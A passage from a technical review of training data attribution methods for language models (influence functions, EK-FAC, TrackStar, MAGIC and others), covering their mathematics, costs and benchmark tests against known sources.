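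(1/*N*) Σ *D*<sub>*i*</sub>(θ, θ<sup>*s*</sup>) − ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ<sup>*s*</sup>‖²

The weights at the end of training are θ<sup>*s*</sup>, whether or not they are at a minimum. The Bregman divergence *D*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how far the model's prediction on example *i* has moved from its prediction with θ<sup>*s*</sup>. The last term penalises movement of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Minimising the sum makes the model worse on *z* while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were.

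The slope of this function at ε = 0 is (*G* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*, θ<sup>*s*</sup>), where *I* is the identity matrix and *G* is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights. *G* has no negative curvature, so adding λ*I* guarantees an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped formula as exact for this function, rather than as an approximation to retraining. Only the slope is exact, so estimating the effect of fully removing an example still means extending that slope in a straight line.

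Bae and colleagues tested this idea by training image classifiers and deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the change in test loss after retraining from scratch, and 0.22 when retraining started from the finished weights. With the proximal Bregman response, the correlation was 0.98. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the three correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty deletions are too few to measure the low correlations precisely, but the gap between them and the correlations for the proximal Bregman response is large.

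This reply gives the scores a definite meaning. For Q17, they describe a finished model that becomes worse at predicting one distance statement but otherwise stays the same. An investigator may instead want to know whether the model would have located Lisbon if it had been trained without that statement, which depends on how training would have gone. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect their estimates to miss developments during training such as the formation of complex circuits, and they tested the estimates only against the proximal Bregman response.

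### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion weights, *G* would have 49 quintillion entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. To avoid some of the work, researchers compute (*G* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*q*) once per query, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example. An older algorithm, LiSSA, finds the first product by repeatedly correcting an estimate. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often take thousands of steps.

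Plain gradient similarity, the method that takes the least compute, replaces the matrix with the identity. The score is then the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive if a small training step on *z* would also make the answer to *q* more probable. Long passages tend to have large gradients and dominate the ranking, so researchers often divide by the lengths of the gradients to get a cosine similarity.

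Leaving out the curvature can make unrelated texts look similar. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of an example and a query are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99. If the training loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, because nearly every text affects the first, the inverse Hessian divides the first term by 100. The score falls to 1 − 1 = 0.

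EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) estimates *G* one layer at a time. For a layer with *M* inputs and *P* outputs, the weight gradient at one token is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If these vectors are roughly independent, an *M* × *M* matrix for the inputs and a *P* × *P* matrix for the outputs are enough to approximate the layer's block of *G*, and the two smaller matrices can be inverted separately. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation but re-estimates the curvature along each one from actual gradients.

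For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full matrix would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 350 million, or 5.25 times the number of weights in the layer. This allowed Grosse and colleagues to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they included only the weights of the MLP layers.

With EK-FAC, the inverse takes little compute, but a search still needs the gradient of every candidate text, and calculating these for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. The first kept only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which misses influential texts that use different words. The second compressed hundreds of query gradients and compared them all with each training gradient in a single pass. This shared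 the computation across queries, but the search still covered only part of the corpus.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, a score also divides into contributions from each layer and each token of the training text. But the gradient at one token reflects the text before and after it, so the highest-scoring token may not be the one whose removal would matter most.

TRAK instead shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to thousands while roughly preserving dot products. It then estimates the curvature from the autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients, which measures how strongly each pair of their entries varies together across examples. The original version takes gradients of a margin between the right answer and the alternatives rather than of the loss.

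Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas in TrackStar. For each text, they compute:

*g*(*z*) = *R*<sup>−1/2</sup> *P* (∇*L*(*z*, θ) / √*V*)

*V* holds the typical squared size of the gradient for each weight, taken from the optimiser (the program that updates the weights). Dividing by the square root of *V* stops a few weights with very large gradients from dominating. *P* is the random compression, and *R* is an autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients. The score is the cosine similarity of *g*(*z*) and *g*(*q*). It can rank texts but no longer estimates a change in loss, because the cosine discards the sizes of the gradients.

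*R* mixes gradients from the training texts with gradients from the test queries. Many queries share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and without the mixing, texts that resemble the template would rank highly for all those queries. In the search of a full pretraining corpus, the query gradients had 99% of the weight. A text's score for one query can therefore depend on which other queries the researchers included.

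Chang and colleagues compute each compressed gradient once and reuse it for every query. Their index of 365 million passages, with 65,536 numbers per passage, takes up 87 terabytes. It covers all the text their 8-billion-parameter model was pretrained on.

### Following the path of training

All of these scores can be computed from one finished model, but this makes it harder to attribute facts learned early. Once a model has mastered a fact, texts that state it produce almost no gradient. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason TrackStar retrieved fewer supporting texts for the most common facts. Pretraining texts about Lisbon could have strongly influenced the model's answer about Q17's river and still produce little gradient in the finished model.

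TracIn addresses this by using checkpoints saved during training. One step on *z* with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), and so lowers the query's loss by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over the checkpoints:

TracIn(*z*, *q*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> η<sub>*t*</sub> ∇*L*(*q*, θ<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, θ<sub>*t*</sub>)

This treats each step's effect as permanent, although later steps may reverse or strengthen it. Unrolled differentiation includes the later steps. If a training run of *T* steps had left *z* out of the update at step *s*, the query's loss at the end would change by about:

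η<sub>*s*</sub> ∇*L*(*q*, θ<sub>*T*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> [∏<sub>*t*=*s*+1</sub><sup>*T*−1</sup> (*I* − η<sub>*t*</sub>*H*<sub>*t*</sub>)] ∇*L*(*z*, θ<sub>*s*</sub>)

Each factor in the brackets carries the change through one more training step, and *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The change shrinks in directions of high curvature, because training on later examples moves the weights back.

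*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* introduced SOURCE, which reduces this computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each. The paper argues that ordinary influence functions fail to account for training in several stages. This matters for Q17 because a finetuned model is trained on one loss and then another, so its final weights may not be near a minimum of the pretraining loss.

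MAGIC differentiates through every step of the actual training run, working backwards from the query's loss to the weight of each training example. This requires recreating the intermediate states of training. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) offer two ways to do so in *Bergson*, EleutherAI's open-source attribution library. For *N* training steps, the original algorithm stores on the order of log *N* checkpoints and does on the order of *N* log *N* computation. Their alternative stores about √*N* checkpoints, but its computation grows only in proportion to *N*. With 10,000 steps, the original stores roughly a dozen checkpoints and the alternative about a hundred. According to *Bergson*'s documentation, MAGIC takes the equivalent of three to five training runs.

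Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after finetuning it on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times on different parts of the data. For 50 test passages, they compared the actual losses with predictions made by adding up the scores of individual examples. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| Method | Treatment of curvature | Needs | Correlation |
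|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Autocorrelation of compressed gradients | One model | 0.184 |
| EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One model | 0.257 |
| SOURCE | One estimate per segment of training | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| MAGIC | Exact at every step | The whole training run | 0.983 |

The test favours MAGIC because the retrained models go through the same process that MAGIC differentiates. TrackStar was at a disadvantage because it compressed its gradients to 1,024 numbers per module. But compression alone doesn't explain the gap between TrackStar and MAGIC, since EK-FAC used its gradients in full and also scored far below MAGIC.

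MAGIC is accurate, but investigators often can't use it. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights, so an investigator can apply MAGIC or SOURCE only to their own finetuning run. They could trace Q17's answer back to the distance statements this way, but not to the pretraining texts about Lisbon. MAGIC also has to work back through training for each query, or for one combined set of queries, whereas a stored index of gradients can be reused for any number of queries. Quirke and colleagues therefore recommend TrackStar or EK-FAC for large numbers of queries, and otherwise the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows.

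### Where errors along the path come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined why attribution methods that follow the path of training give inaccurate estimates. They left one example out of one update, completed the rest of training as before, and compared the real change in loss with the methods' estimates.

The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. The formula for unrolled differentiation assumes stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights in direct proportion to the gradient. Developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale each weight's update. Leaving out one example therefore changes later updates in ways the formula ignores. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. For GPT-2, at the lowest learning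 rate they tried, it raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.480 to 0.842. For Llama 3.2-1B, finetuned on instructions, the correlation rose from 0.330 to 0.665.

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps depart further from a straight line, and with the number of steps left, because errors accumulate. For the same Llama model at a learning rate 12 times as high, even the corrected method reached only 0.276. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples will have large errors. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors.

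MAGIC avoids the mismatch by differentiating through the model's actual training updates, but it also relies on linear extrapolation, so its score of 0.983 may not hold at high learning rates. EleutherAI claims correlations above 0.9 only for "well-behaved settings".

### Training runs that differ by chance

A second objection is that the leave-one-out effect may not be a single number. Two training runs on identical data usually produce different models, because they start from different random weights or use the examples in a different order. If one run includes *z* and the other doesn't, part of the difference between the resulting models is due to chance. When *z* is one example among millions, chance may account for nearly all of that difference.

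Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, respond by changing what attribution should predict. They treat training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. The influence of *z* is then the difference between two distributions of outputs, one for training with *z* and one for training without it:

DistInf(*z*) = Δ(outputs with *z* ‖ outputs without *z*)

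Δ can be any measure of difference, such as the change in the output's mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that a method based on averages would have missed.

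The distinction matters for experiments such as Betley and colleagues' on US presidents, where success depended on the random seed. Suppose that removing some examples lowered the share of successful runs from 60% to 40%. The average would fall by 20 percentage points, but each run would still either succeed or fail. For a particular model that had succeeded, the estimate would show only that removing the examples made success less likely.

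To estimate the two distributions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full data and use unrolled differentiation to adjust each one as if *z* were missing. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions after long training, even when the loss has many minima. In the three-number case, if gradient descent starts at 3 with a learning rate of 0.1 and the number 6 loses its weight, unrolling predicts a change of −1 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*T*</sup>) after *T* steps. This is −0.65 after 10 steps and −0.99 after 50, approaching the influence function's estimate of −1. That limit falls short of the true change of −1.5 because it is a straight-line estimate.

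### Effects of groups

Predicting the effect of removing many examples usually means adding up their separate scores. The three-number case shows how this can fail. Removing the 2 alone moves the mean from 3 to 3.5, a change of +0.5, and removing the 6 alone moves it to 1.5, a change of −1.5. These effects add up to −1, but removing both numbers leaves only the 1, so the real change is −2. Adding the exact leave-one-out effects therefore gives half the real change, and adding the influence estimates, +0.33 and −1, gives a third of it.

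The error arises because each number matters more once the other has been removed. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation's error also rose sharply in a small image classifier as they removed a larger share of the data. Improving the inverse Hessian would not fix this for Q17's distances, which matter as a group but hardly at all individually.

The Shapley value averages an example's contribution over every possible subset of the data, which avoids adding separate effects. Computing it exactly requires a training run for each subset. Three examples have eight subsets, including the empty one, and 300 examples have more than 10<sup>90</sup>.

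### Three questions that the scores are used to answer

One form of attribution looks for text that states a fact. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) calls this pinpoint provenance and defines it as ranking documents by how well they support a model's response. A word-matching search can often find such a text, but because it uses only the documents' content, it would return the same text for a model that had never trained on it. For Q17, the new name for Lisbon, a search could find pages that place Lisbon on the Tagus, but no document places Q17 there.

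The leave-one-out effect and its approximations are used to identify which training text caused an output, and the text they identify need not state the fact. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace the answer "Germany" for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, and the top result was a listing for a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. They suggest that such texts can affect a model's general expectations about names and places. A high score can also be noise, so reading the text isn't enough to tell whether it was a cause.

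The result depends on how the investigator measures the output. A text may raise the probability of "the Tagus" only because it makes river names more likely in general. Sindlinger and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the text's influence on a wrong answer, such as "the Douro" for Q17, from its influence on the right one. Behaviour such as emergent misalignment has no single right answer, so Quirke and colleagues generate several responses, have another model score how strongly each shows the behaviour, and trace the gradient of a loss weighted by those scores.

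**Which text should a developer remove to change the output?** A developer who wants the model to stop naming the river needs to know what would happen if texts were removed, usually many at once. Some tests measure the effect of adding text instead. Chang and colleagues train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved text and record how much the answer's probability rises. Adding and removing an example can have effects of different sizes. In the three-number case, adding a second 6 would raise the mean by 0.75, while removing the existing 6 lowers it by 1.5. A straight-line estimate would make the two effects equal and opposite.

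For Q17, the developer would have to remove enough distance statements that the rest no longer locate the city. The developer could use a ranking to choose which statements to remove first, but would have to retrain the model to find out how many removals are enough.

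## Whether attribution scores find the true source

To check whether an attribution method works, researchers need cases where they already know the source. They can finetune a model on invented information, which it could have learned only from their documents, or train small models with and without certain sentences. They can check much less on real pretraining corpora.

### Functions that only the finetuning data could teach

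Yu and colleagues built a set of such cases, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They added new tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Some tokens named functions and others were answers. Each function returns the same answer for every input, so a document might state that f2 returns v2. Another model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. After finetuning, they gave Qwen prompts to complete, such as "The output of f2(67) is". The documents about the functions never contain the phrase "the output of" or any input from 1 to 100, so the model could not answer by completing a memorised sentence.

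The researchers taught 50 functions at a time and varied *N*, the number of documents about each one. They measured recall, the share of a function's *N* documents that an attribution method ranks in its top *N*. A random ranking would score 0.02.

With one document per function, TRAK's recall was 0.88 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's fell to 0.07 and EK-FAC's to 0.45. Averaged across the values of *N*, TrackStar's recall was 0.14 and that of the plain dot product of gradients was 0.07. By contrast, the models answered every question correctly with at least five documents per function.

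Repetition may not be the only reason for the decline. TRAK's scores used gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers, its recall fell less, from 0.97 to 0.51. The researchers also kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were 50.

A low rank can be a reasonable estimate of a document's influence, since removing one of 50 documents that state the same fact should barely change the answer. CATT still counts a missed document as a failure, because recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state the fact.

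In another version of the test, Yu and colleagues added one distractor for every document about a function. Each distractor is a single line worded like the test question, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", but about a function the questions never mention. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. The models did not need the distractors to answer correctly, since models trained without them were more accurate on average.

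Distractors lower recall partly because they resemble the question and partly because they are short. They have about 12 tokens, while the other documents have about 240. The standard score averages over all of a document's tokens, so a short document with one relevant token has an advantage over a long one. Summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44.

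A second task used ordinary words. Each invented rule sent one kind of object to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on a single property. For example, a suitcase might go to Birch if it had a red strap, whether or not it was torn, heavy or locked. The questions used a new noun, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties. No gradient-based method scored above 0.32 on this task in the main comparison.

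### Why the right documents ranked low

Scores for individual tokens revealed two causes. The first is the loss. Attribution methods usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for a token that the model predicts with probability *p*. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

∇*L*<sub>cross-entropy</sub> = (1 − *p*) ∇*L*<sub>log-odds</sub>

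Cross-entropy gradients, unlike log-odds gradients, contain the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.5, or 50 times as large, for a token with a probability of 0.5. A model that has learned that f2 returns v2 predicts "v2" confidently in the documents it learned this from, so cross-entropy nearly removes the most relevant token from the score.

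The second cause is that each document's score is an average over its tokens. Only a few tokens state what the function returns, and the average mixes their scores with those of hundreds of others. The researchers therefore tried keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

In one test with distractors and 50 documents per function, the dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, while using log-odds instead of cross-entropy with all the tokens raised it to 0.35. With both changes, recall reached 1.00. Across six methods that normally use cross-entropy, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (the dot product) percentage points.

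Even with the changes, TrackStar's recall with distractors was only 0.13. On the routing rules, EK-FAC did best with an average of 0.55, compared with 0.19 before. In one routing example, log-odds alone moved a correct document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12, but a developer who read only the top ten would still have missed it. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and a developer who doesn't know the true source has no direct way to choose it.

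### Word matching and questions under another name

Yu and colleagues also tested BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, but it found every document about the functions and the routing rules. With distractors, its average recall was still 0.96.

It succeeded because the questions repeat distinctive words from the documents. The function names are new, and a question about f2 contains the token "f2", which appears in every document about that function and in no others. The routing questions replace "suitcase" with "valise" but keep words such as "torn" and "red strap", which appear in only one rule.

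BM25 would have the same advantage with Q17. A search for "Which river does Q17 stand on?" would return the distance statements, because they all contain "Q17". The question doesn't mention Lisbon, so the developer would have to add a word from the answer, such as "Tagus", to find pretraining texts about the city.

Word matching should work much worse for a name that was absent from finetuning. When a model finetuned on insecure code outputs the word "insecure" to describe its code, that word may not appear in any of its finetuning examples. BM25 would then rank security articles above the code that changed the model's behaviour. If a developer finetunes a model on a fact about Prince and then asks about Prince Roger Nelson, a search for the rarer words "Roger" and "Nelson" could miss the documents that contain the fact.

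Gradient-based methods compare how two texts would change the weights, so they don't need shared words and could in principle connect an alias with documents that use the original name. CATT doesn't test this, since its function questions always use the trained name. Its routing questions come closest because they use new nouns, and gradient-based methods did worse on them than on the function questions. But the two tasks differ in so many ways that the new nouns may not be the reason.

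A direct test would define an alias for f2 in a separate document and ask the question using the alias. Answering would then require both the alias's definition and the documents about f2, so a good attribution method should find both. BM25 would find the definition by matching the alias, but it would have no basis for ranking the documents about f2 highly.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

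Even a perfect search for documents that state a fact may miss the ones a model depends on. Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark in which annotations link each fact to the training examples that state it. They finetuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples. They then chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before finetuning and right afterwards. 11,522 examples stated these facts.

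The researchers used several methods to choose 11,522 examples to remove, then retrained the model without them. Models retrained on all the data got an average of 86% of the 50 facts right, and the table shows how far accuracy fell below that.

| Examples removed | Share of the examples stating each fact | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All those that state the facts | 100% | 9 |
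| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK, standard version | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, standard version | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |

Removing the examples EK-FAC chose did much more damage than removing every example that stated a fact, even though most of EK-FAC's examples did not state it. BM25 would have been by far the best method if recall had been the only measure.

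The model must have learned most of the facts another way. The annotations may have missed some statements, or related facts may have suggested the answer. Pretraining may also have made the right answer likely enough that finetuning on other facts of the same type made it the first choice. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

EK-FAC's selection wasn't specific to the 50 facts either. Removing the examples it selected with log-odds also lowered accuracy by 15 points on other facts about the same relations, such as birthplaces, but hardly changed accuracy on facts about other relations. Yu and colleagues explain that some of the selected examples teach what kind of answer a relation requires. The scores had therefore found examples that affected the model's accuracy, but some of them supported a whole category of answers.

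The same division appeared in a TrackStar search of the full pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding texts that influenced the model's answers but worse at finding texts that stated the facts. The texts that influenced an answer were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained on more text.

### Sentences removed before pretraining

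Sindlinger and colleagues applied the known-source test to pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that had a particular property. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were evidently needed to learn it. They then searched a sample of about five million sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

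Four of the properties were grammatical. For example, English allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself". The others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

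For models trained on at least 1.3 billion tokens, removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy to about chance or lower for three of the four grammatical properties. The exception was the "there are" construction, which the models learned easily and the filter may not have removed completely.

Facts were much harder to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its data supported, and the model trained on the filtered data still learned all but 261 of these. The filters may have missed unusual ways of naming a person or place, and some right answers may have been lucky guesses of a common option. But the result resembles the one for mT5-small, where most of the facts also remained after the texts that stated them were removed.

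Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution only on questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They ranked sentences by their influence on the right answer minus their influence on a wrong one. For the "there are" construction, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the property. For "himself" and "herself", the share was 30% in the largest model. The best method reached at most 35% for facts in a mixed corpus and 26% for facts in Wikipedia.

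BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", probably because the right and wrong sentences differ only in that word. It matched the best attribution method on one other grammatical property but did worse on the remaining two and on facts. When "Paris is in France" is compared with "Paris is in Germany", BM25 can match only the country names, so it scored sentences that mentioned only France about as highly as those that mentioned both Paris and France.

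Many of the sentences without the property were still related to the test case. For "The boy hurt himself", an example such as "The boy hurt his knee" may also help, because it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. The researchers counted only sentences with both names as correct, although they had also removed some sentences with one name before training the filtered model. The precision figures may therefore understate how well the scores recovered the removed data.

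Other high scores were artifacts of the method. About 22% of the top-scoring sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight. Averaging over tokens had a similar effect on the short distractors in CATT.

For Q17, a search of pretraining data would probably return many texts that mention Lisbon or the Tagus but not both. Some of these texts could have helped the model learn about the city or the river, but only retraining could confirm this. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the individual sentences that ranked highest.

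In ordinary use, subtracting the influence on a wrong answer requires someone to know which answer is right and to write a closely matched alternative. Ranking by influence on the right answer alone gave similar results for facts and two of the grammatical properties, but not for the other two, one of which involved "himself" and "herself". The experiments used one random seed and models far smaller than current ones, so the percentages may not carry over to other runs or larger models.

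### Facts and procedures in larger models

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared the texts that influence factual answers with those that influence reasoning in larger models. The study used EK-FAC on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It ranked five million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions asked for simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution to a linear equation.

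The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the larger model. For mathematical questions, the top 500 almost never contained the answer, even when it was elsewhere in the five million documents.

A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas each factual question mostly had its own influential documents. For most slope questions, the top 100 or so documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models used procedures learned in pretraining rather than retrieving stored solutions.

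This evidence fits their conclusion, but some of the correlation could come from wording and layout, which questions of the same type share along with a procedure. The distractors in CATT show that gradient scores can respond strongly to format. Shared format doesn't explain the documents with slope formulas as easily, but the researchers would have had to pretrain again without those documents to confirm that they taught the procedure. When the researchers removed high-scoring documents from a finetuning set, accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

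The lower figure for the larger model seems to conflict with the TrackStar result, in which influential texts were more likely to state the fact for larger models. But the two Command R models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions, and the researchers deliberately included questions that each model answered wrongly. They also searched only a sample of the corpus, which may not have included the text that taught a fact.

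Ruis and colleagues also left the finetuning data out of their calculation. They took the questions' gradients from finetuned models and the documents' gradients from the models before finetuning. For Q17, a search like this could return pretraining texts about rivers or distances, but not the finetuning statements that gave Q17 its meaning.

### Traits and broad behaviours

For a broad trait such as misalignment, attribution scores based on the loss on a single answer can rank the wrong training texts highly. Suppose a misaligned model answers a question about boredom by recommending a crime. The loss covers every word of the answer, including the ordinary ones about being bored, so texts about boredom may score as highly as texts that encourage crime.

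Sindlinger and colleagues cite Kowal and colleagues, who found that scores based on the loss tend to pick out examples tied to general concepts in the question. Scores based on a measure of the trait itself recovered the relevant examples more directly. For example, a developer studying emergent misalignment could measure how strongly training examples affect the "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o. This would help separate the trait from the subject of the question, but the developer would still need to retrain the model to find out whether the examples caused the trait.

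In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such retraining tests on abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score finetuning examples by their estimated effect on 300 appropriate refusals, such as declining to predict when AI will take over the world. They selected the highest-scoring examples, which should strengthen abstention, and the lowest-scoring, which should weaken it. Each group was usually 2.5% of the finetuning data.

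They then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters after changing the selected examples in one of four ways: deleting them, doubling their weight, rewriting the responses to decline the question, or rewriting them to answer it. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly selected examples.

Deleting examples or changing their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. This is a serious failure because an influence function is meant to estimate the effect of changing an example's weight.

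Rewriting the responses worked much better. OLMo2-7B declined 47% of unanswerable questions after ordinary finetuning, and 50% when the researchers rewrote the responses in random examples as refusals. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples instead raised this to 60%, and rewriting the lowest-scoring ones raised it to 63%. The model also declined more questions it should have answered. The share of declined questions that were unanswerable fell from 77% to 71% with the highest-scoring examples and to 68% with the lowest-scoring ones.

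The lowest-scoring texts can be good ones to rewrite. In one, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response described both pieces anyway. Replacing it with a response that declines the question reverses what a model would learn from the example. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new responses, the scores of the lowest-scoring examples changed from negative to positive.

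The scores therefore found examples relevant to abstention, and random selection did not work as well. But rewriting a response adds new information to the training data, so a resulting change in the model doesn't show that the old response caused its behaviour. Developers can use this result to choose which examples to edit, but the deletion tests, which mostly failed, are better evidence about the original cause.

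Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast in OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The ordinary model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. Doubling the weight of examples that should have weakened refusal raised the score to 0.863, and doubling the weight of those that should have strengthened it lowered the score to 0.816. Both effects are small and in the wrong direction. Rewriting the examples with high attribution scores so that they refuse raised the HarmBench score to 0.859, but the model's score for handling harmless prompts on another test fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

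These failures seem inconsistent with the FTRACE-TREX results, where removing high-scoring examples had large effects. This may be because FTRACE-TREX used a separate ranking for each fact, and each fact could depend on a fairly small set of examples. Thousands of examples may each contribute a little to abstention, in which case the remaining 97.5% of the data could make up for a deleted group. The methods also differed, since the largest effects on facts came from log-odds gradients, which Luo and colleagues did not use.

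### When a ranking is good enough to use

A developer can test an attribution method on their own model before relying on it. For Q17, they could add documents about several invented functions to the finetuning data and check whether the method finds them. Some test questions should use a name that the documents don't contain. The developer could also use this test to choose the loss and the number of tokens to keep. A method that finds the function documents might still fail on Q17, because a distance statement is only one small part of the evidence about a city.

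The developer could then remove the highest-ranked distance statements, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. If the model can no longer name the river after the ranked removal but can after the random one, the ranking has found statements that matter for that answer. The developer should repeat both runs with several seeds. They should also check questions about the other labelled cities, since the selected statements may have taught the model how to interpret distances in general. If neither removal changes the answer, they may have removed too few statements to test the ranking.

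They can't usually do this for the pretraining texts about Lisbon and the Tagus, so a high rank only shows them which of those texts to investigate.

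## Dividing credit between pretraining and finetuning

A developer with unlimited computing power wouldn't need attribution scores, because they could remove any text from the training data, retrain the model, and measure how often it still named Q17's river. But even with perfect measurements, they might not be able to say what share of the answer came from pretraining.

### Shares that add up to more than the whole

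Suppose the developer trains four versions of the model, with or without the texts that place Lisbon on the Tagus in the pretraining data, and with or without the distance statements about Q17 in the finetuning data. The table gives invented success rates for each version on the question about Q17's river.

| | Without the Q17 statements | With the Q17 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Lisbon–Tagus texts | 0% | 5% |
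| With the Lisbon–Tagus texts | 0% | 80% |

Pretraining is otherwise the same, so all four versions know English and basic geography. The 5% comes from lucky guesses about the river by a model that has only the distance statements.

Removing the distance statements from the full model lowers its score by 80 points, and removing the river texts lowers it by 75. The losses add up to 155 points, almost twice the 80 that need explaining. Both measurements are correct, but adding them counts 75 points twice, because those points appear only when the model has both sources.

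The developer could instead add the sources one at a time, so that the contributions add up to 80. But the result then depends on the order. If the river texts come first, they contribute 0 points and the distance statements contribute 80. If the distance statements come first, they contribute 5 points and the river texts contribute 75. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

- distance statements: (80 + 5) / 2 = 42.5 points
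- river texts: (0 + 75) / 2 = 37.5 points

This gives the distance statements the 5 points they achieve alone and divides the other 75 equally between them and pretraining. The equal division comes from the rule, not from any measurement. One could reasonably assign credit in the order training happened instead, which gives finetuning all 80 points, but pretraining would then get no credit for any fact that the model could use only after finetuning.

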